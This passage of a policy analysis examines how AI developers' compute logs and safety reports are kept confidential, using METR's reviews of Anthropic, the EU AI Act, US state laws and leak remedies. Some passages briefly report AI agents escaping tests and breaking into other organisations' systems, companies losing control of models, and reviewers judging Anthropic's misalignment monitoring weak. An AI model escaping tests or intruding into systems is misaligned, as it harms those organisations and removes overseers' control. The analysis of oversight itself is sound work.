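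The OPCW was judging a breach that had embarrassed it, although the investigators came from outside. Supporters of Russia and Syria praised the two men as whistleblowers, and the dispute over the Douma findings continued. An escrow agent can learn from the leak without deciding who was right about Douma. Staff who believe that their employer is hiding the truth may feel that exposing it matters more than honoring a secrecy agreement. The OPCW responded with compulsory training and yearly staff declarations, which would probably do little to stop such a person. A split key and a reading room without USB ports would make copying much harder. The agent would also need a legitimate way for its staff to report concerns.

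Outsiders have also targeted the OPCW. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers near its headquarters with equipment for breaking into its Wi-Fi network. A third party holding the logs of frontier AI developers should expect to be targeted at least as much.

### METR's access to withheld evidence at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, recently read material that a developer withholds from the public. METR was reviewing evidence about safety rather than checking compute logs against a legal limit, but the case raises the same question of what a third party may say about records that others can't see.

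The August public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) omits some confidential material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in the company's methods, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

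Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. The withheld material therefore made a difference, and the public learned in which direction. Readers still had to trust METR's account of how weak the monitoring was.

METR's next project involved far more access. Abdullahi (2026) reported on the arrangement in October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, staff numbers, AI use and training compute. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the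 work.

This time Anthropic used its right to redact. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The terms let METR disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Every escrow agent should have the right to make these disclosures, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the developer has removed important evidence from a report.

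A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how much the wording of a public summary can matter. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's account. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. A yes-or-no report on a compute threshold would likewise not show how close the figure was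 to the threshold.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has since criticised Anthropic in print, which is some evidence that it can judge the company fairly. But the point about authority still holds, because a developer that dislikes an escrow agent's conclusions could end the arrangement. METR acknowledged a similar weakness in an evaluation of OpenAI, which had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight. An escrow contract should therefore run for a fixed term, and the agent should keep its existing deposits if the developer leaves.

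Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries more about the judgement outsiders have to exercise. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, so an evaluator who bases a verdict on secret evidence is asking the public to trust an opinion. This is a strong objection to private safety reviews. It is weaker when the agent only has to establish whether a run used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, since two competent examiners with the same complete logs and an agreed counting rule should reach the same answer.

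## Legal protection for what developers tell governments

A developer can negotiate with an escrow agent over who may open its logs, but not with a regulator that has a legal right to demand information. Its protection then depends on what the law lets officials do with that information.

| Regime | Who is covered | What the authority can obtain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Architecture, size, data, compute, training time and energy, plus weights and code for an evaluation | Enforceable since August 2026 |
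| US Commerce Department proposal | Developers planning a run above 10²⁶ operations, and owners of very large clusters | Quarterly plans, security measures and test results | Never adopted |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same, plus registration of large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
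| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could influence opinion | Security assessments, algorithm filings and explanations of training data | In force since August 2023 |

### What the EU AI Act makes developers document

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Annex XI, the documentation must cover the architecture, the number of parameters, the amount and origin of the training data, the training compute, the training time and the energy used. Officials who have it don't need to infer a model's size from its compute total. The documentation must also explain the main design choices and the reasons for them, which a competitor might value more than any of the numbers.

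This documentation still contains much less than a workload log. It describes one model, so it needn't list abandoned experiments or individual jobs, and it contains no customers' conversations. Providers who publish a model's weights and architecture under an open licence don't have to prepare it unless the model poses systemic risk, which the act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

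A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so a notification can reveal a model that competitors don't yet know about. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses placing the trigger at the point where a developer commits resources, before training starts. This would give the Commission more time to prepare but also make the notification more valuable to a thief.

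The public receives a summary of the content used for training. The act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A model's presence on the list suggests that its training compute passed 10²⁵ FLOP, although the Commission can designate models trained with less for other reasons.

Providers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice or by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The code, published in July 2025, includes a documentation form for training compute, which gives national authorities the order of magnitude and the AI Office at least two significant figures. The code also lets companies remove sensitive commercial information from the safety reports they publish.

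### The confidentiality duty and its exceptions

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the act to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it.

Article 78 began to apply on 2 August 2025. Article 113 lists it among the provisions that started a year before most of the act, and the law firm Loyens & Loeff gives the same date in *The second wave of AI Act provisions enters into force*. Some websites incorrectly give 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendments changed other deadlines, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to those amendments, records no change to Article 78.

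*Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, by Simmons & Simmons, explains that the Commission did not get its full investigative powers in August 2025, contrary to many reports. The confusion may come from the separate date for enforcement. For a year, providers had duties that the Commission couldn't enforce with fines. According to the European Commission, models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

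The strict-necessity rule could be the most useful protection for workload logs. If the Commission only needs to know whether a run passed 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer can argue that the Commission should accept a verified total instead of asking for every job record. The Commission can answer that it needs the records to verify the total, so the developer's argument depends on whether the technical methods described earlier can verify it without them.

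The deletion rule is weaker than it looks because the Commission could plausibly need the evidence for as long as it can impose a fine. Under its procedural rules, that is five years from the violation, and investigative steps can extend it to ten years, or longer if there is a court case.

Article 78 has several exceptions. It doesn't protect trade secrets where the EU's trade secrets directive permits disclosure, such as to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest or to exercise freedom of expression. Authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, and companies must still provide evidence under criminal law. The Commission and national governments may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality.

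Members of the public can request documents under the EU's general access rules, which let the Commission withhold them to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Unlike the clause on individual data centres discussed earlier, Article 78 does not classify every filing as commercially sensitive in advance, so the Commission has to consider what a document contains.

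### How far the Commission can look

In July 2026 the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets detailed rules for evaluating models and conducting cases against their providers. The Commission can ask for access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It has to specify what access it wants and on what conditions, and the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation.

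The Commission may also require a provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. This prevents a developer from learning the tests and preparing its model for them, but it also removes the developer's best evidence if an evaluator copies something. A compromise would be to encrypt the access log and let a court open it if there were evidence of a leak.

Outside experts can carry out the evaluations. Before appointing one, the Commission has to consider the expert's security procedures and any contracts with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. Providers can object to an appointment, but their objection is grounds for ending it only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria. This makes it harder for a company to delay an evaluation by challenging every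 expert, but gives it little protection when it has reason to distrust an expert and lacks that proof.

#### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used these powers after AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies partly on a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

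People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission also wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies as of 6 December. It could open formal cases in December or January. The reported topics do not include compute totals, so the inquiries do not yet test how the EU handles workload logs.

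The companies may have a stronger defence than trade secrecy, because the act exempts research and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during internal tests. If they are right, the Commission could have no power to demand some of the most revealing records, even if it promised to store them securely. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

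#### What a competitor could learn from the case file

If the Commission opens a case and sends its preliminary findings, the accused company gets the right to see the evidence. The company itself receives redacted documents, but a small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the complete file, on condition that they don't show it to their client. For example, if the file in a case against Anthropic included a document supplied by OpenAI, Anthropic's outside experts could read the parts redacted from Anthropic's own copy. The Commission can refuse even this access in exceptional circumstances, if the likely harm outweighs the document's importance to the defence.

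If one of these experts joins a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it, the expert and the accused company must report the move to the Commission. The expert must also confirm that they no longer have the documents and will keep their contents secret. The rules don't ban the move, and nobody can verify that the expert has forgotten the ideas in the documents.

Companies can't keep material secret just by marking it confidential. The Commission can make them justify each claim, supply a redacted version and describe what they removed. If a company doesn't do so, the Commission may treat the information as public. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure, but must wait at least another week, which gives the company time to ask a court to intervene.

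### The American plan for quarterly compute reports

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule under President Biden's executive order on AI. It would have applied to anyone in the United States who planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations within six months. Meta's Llama 3.1 training run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below that threshold. The rule would also have covered anyone acquiring a tightly connected cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is equivalent to about 101,000 H100 chips at their peak 16-bit speed.

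Covered companies would have reported their plans every quarter and answered the department's follow-up questions. The topics included how they protected their training runs and model weights, who owned the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. The reports would have shown which companies were about to start very large runs, even though they would have contained no operation traces.

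The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information about industries important to national defence. When a company asks for confidential treatment under the act, officials may not disclose the information unless the president decides that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. Anyone who deliberately breaks this rule faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The penalty would not necessarily apply to leaks caused by carelessness or hacking, and the maximum fine is tiny compared with the value of a frontier model.

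President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had adopted the rule. The department had already used the act in early 2024 to demand information from leading developers, but regular reporting never began. A later president could order it again if Congress keeps the relevant parts of the act in force. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing programme. The government could then demand their code, training data and weights.

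#### Public-records requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US federal agency. Its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone outside the federal government. A chip-hour total would probably qualify as commercial information even if it didn't meet the stricter definition of a trade secret.

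Until 2019, courts usually asked whether releasing information that companies had to submit would cause substantial competitive harm. That year, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court rejected this test. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Developers can easily meet these conditions. A 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act still requires agencies to foresee some harm before withholding a record, unless another law prohibits its release.

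Another FOIA exemption covers information that a different statute requires agencies to keep secret, and the Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause could meet that requirement. An agency also normally warns a company before releasing material the company has marked as confidential. The company can then sue to stop the release, which is called a reverse-FOIA case.

These rules protect records from public requests but not from hackers. Unlike the EU's strict-necessity rule, they also don't limit how much the government can collect.

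### California and New York

State laws have adopted the federal proposal's threshold but not its compute reporting. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and a similar Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

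New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must report incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). They must also register with a new state office, which opened its online portal in November. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and has set up an AI unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

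The laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the safety reports don't have to include a FLOP total. If a company falsely claimed to have stayed below the threshold, the reports would not reveal it. The attorney general could still investigate, but would need evidence from another source, perhaps an employee or a cloud provider.

#### Redactions and exemptions

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also allowed trade-secret redactions, and later amendments to the act borrowed heavily from SB 53.

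Under the EU's AI Act, a trade-secret claim affects who may read a document after the regulator has received it. Under SB 53, by contrast, the redacted public version may be the only one that anyone outside the company sees, unless investigators demand the original. The five-year storage rule makes such a demand possible, but the state has no sealed copy or hash to show that the stored version is the one the company had at the time. A company could easily fix this by publishing a hash of the full document alongside the redacted one.

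Reports sent directly to the states get broader protection. Both laws exempt incident reports and assessments of internal risks from public-records requests. The exemption covers the whole report, so an official doesn't have to separate a secret model design from an ordinary description of what went wrong.

The public will get annual summaries. In New York, these start in 2028 and contain anonymised, aggregated information, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The summaries may not keep developers anonymous for long, because so few companies have to report. If only one developer has a widely publicised incident in a year, readers will easily recognise that developer in the summary, just as a competitor can often identify the largest contributor to an industry total.

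### China's filing rules

China regulates AI services mainly by their content and effects, and its 2023 rules on generative AI set no compute threshold. Providers of services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator publishes lists of the services and algorithms that have completed this process.

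During an inspection, a provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, how it labelled the data and how its algorithm works. Officials and others involved must keep commercial secrets, state secrets and personal information confidential. The rules address the same danger as Article 78 but give foreign governments no way to check whether officials obey. A developer worried about its data reaching a state-backed competitor would find little reassurance in this duty, because the same state enforces it.

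### What happens after a leak

#### A hacked agency

Regulators are attractive targets for hackers even when their staff follow the rules. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took companies' unpublished earnings reports. The commission later accused a hacker and a group of traders of using 157 of these reports to make at least $4.1 million. The companies had to file with the agency, as developers would under a mandatory compute-reporting law.

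A developer could sue the thief under trade-secret law, and American prosecutors can charge the thief with stealing secrets for a foreign government. Neither remedy helps much if the thief is an intelligence officer in a country that won't extradite its own agents. Suing the agency is also difficult, because American courts often treat decisions about how to protect government systems as matters of official discretion, for which the government is immune.

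The EU must compensate people for damage its institutions cause if they can show a sufficiently serious breach of the law, actual damage and a causal link. One successful claim came from Stanley Adams, who gave the Commission evidence in the 1970s that his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, was breaking competition law. The Commission later passed documents to Roche that helped it identify him, and failed to warn him that he risked prosecution in Switzerland, where he was arrested. In 1985 the EU's Court of Justice held the Commission liable but halved his compensation because he had not protected himself adequately.

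That case involved a careless disclosure by officials. A developer whose weights were stolen by a sophisticated hacker would find it harder to prove a serious breach, since good security can still fail. Even if the developer won compensation, it couldn't use the money to retrieve the weights.

American law may offer compensation when a government deliberately breaks a promise of confidentiality. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency were property. If the agency disclosed data that it had guaranteed by law to keep secret, this could be a taking that required compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted after Congress changed the law to permit disclosure. A company's claim can therefore depend more on what the government had promised when the company filed its report than on the report's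 value. A legislature that wants to publish compute totals later would be wise to say so at the start.

#### Agencies that share reports

Each agency that receives a copy of a report is another place it can leak from. Under SB 53, California officials who pass on incident reports must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, while New York's office "may consider" them. A report that New York passes to another government body remains exempt from New York's public-records law, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. But that exemption doesn't apply under other states' laws, so if the report goes to Ohio, the developer has to rely on Ohio's exemptions.

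Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using a platform that financial regulators already have. The motive is reasonable, because incidents can begin with internal models that the public never sees, and a danger discovered in New York may also matter elsewhere. The risk depends on whether the states download the reports. Suppose 50 agencies each kept their own copy and each had an independent 2% chance of a serious breach every year. The chance of at least one breach would be

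1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If they all read a single copy on a well-defended platform, attackers would have fewer targets, although one flaw could expose everything. The platform could also record who opened each report, which would make it easier to find the source of a leak.

#### An official who joins a competitor

EU officials have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave. For two years after leaving, they must also tell their institution about any job they want to take, and the institution can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests. The European Commission says that each member of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office has signed a declaration of confidentiality. Confidentiality is already a practical concern for the panel, which met in October 2026 to discuss incidents in which companies lost control of models.

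American federal employees who disclose trade secrets without permission can lose their jobs and be imprisoned for up to a year. But that law applies to someone "being an officer or employee", so it is a doubtful basis for prosecuting someone who has already left. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause covers any person, and ordinary trade-secret law can also apply to former officials.

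Such laws work much better against someone who takes files than against someone who remembers what was in them. A former regulator who had read job records might advise a new employer not to bother with a certain training method, without mentioning that another company had spent six months failing to make it work. The employer would gain from the secret, and the developer would have almost no evidence of the leak. Limiting what officials can read is better protection than a longer ban on changing jobs. Only about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, so restricting detailed records to a small group should be practical.

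#### A foreign government

When the EU shares information with another country's regulator, Article 78 requires an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Article 78 doesn't give the developer a right to be told about the sharing or to object to it. If an official in the receiving country leaks the information, EU authorities can complain and stop sharing, but they usually can't punish the official. Sovereign immunity may also prevent the developer from suing the foreign state.

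This is tolerable for a compute total shared with a close ally. If the recipient is a rival state, the treaty-body leaks described in the previous section are a strong reason to send only a verdict from a secure examination environment.

### Is the protection too weak, or the secrecy too strong?

Developers have good reason to call the protection weak. Article 78 sets duties for officials but provides no penalty of its own for breaking them and no compensation for victims. The RAISE Act bars private lawsuits under its provisions, and its fines apply to developers. Legal penalties are also least likely to deter hackers and foreign states, which cause the most serious losses. Like the broader case against sharing logs, these weaknesses are a better reason to insist that officials examine weights and training traces on site than to withhold a compute total.

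The opposite complaint is that companies use trade-secret claims to escape scrutiny. Gauci's earlier warning about delay concerns AI, but such claims have a longer record in chemical regulation. In 2005, the US Government Accountability Office reported that about 95% of companies' notices about new chemicals contained information they claimed was confidential. The Environmental Protection Agency rarely challenged these claims because doing so took too many staff. Some claims were surely genuine, but companies had little to lose by making weak ones.

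Congress responded in 2016 by requiring companies to justify most claims when they file and the agency to review a share of them. Most claims now expire after ten years unless the company renews them. A similar system would suit compute reporting, though claims should expire much sooner. Plans for a training run are highly sensitive the month before it starts, but the run's total FLOP count is much less useful to competitors two years after the model's release, when they have moved on to larger models. Weights, security arrangements and customers' conversations could need protection for far longer.

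The two complaints partly concern different readers. A developer can reasonably claim trade secrecy when a journalist wants a model's architecture, but the claim is weak when a regulator needs to know whether the model passed a legal threshold. Article 53 reflects this difference by requiring providers to hand over documentation "including trade secrets", subject to Article 78. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave developers more say over what to disclose, because they regulate mostly through documents that developers write and redact themselves.

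Even when the regulator sees everything, exempting whole incident reports from public disclosure prevents outsiders from telling whether an agency ignored a warning or let a company off lightly. California and New York could reduce this problem without exposing model designs by publishing the number of reports, how long each investigation took and what action followed. They could also release incident reports after a fixed delay, with the sensitive parts removed. The EU's procedure of justifying each redaction is better than a blanket exemption, but it will work only if the AI Office has enough staff to read the justifications.
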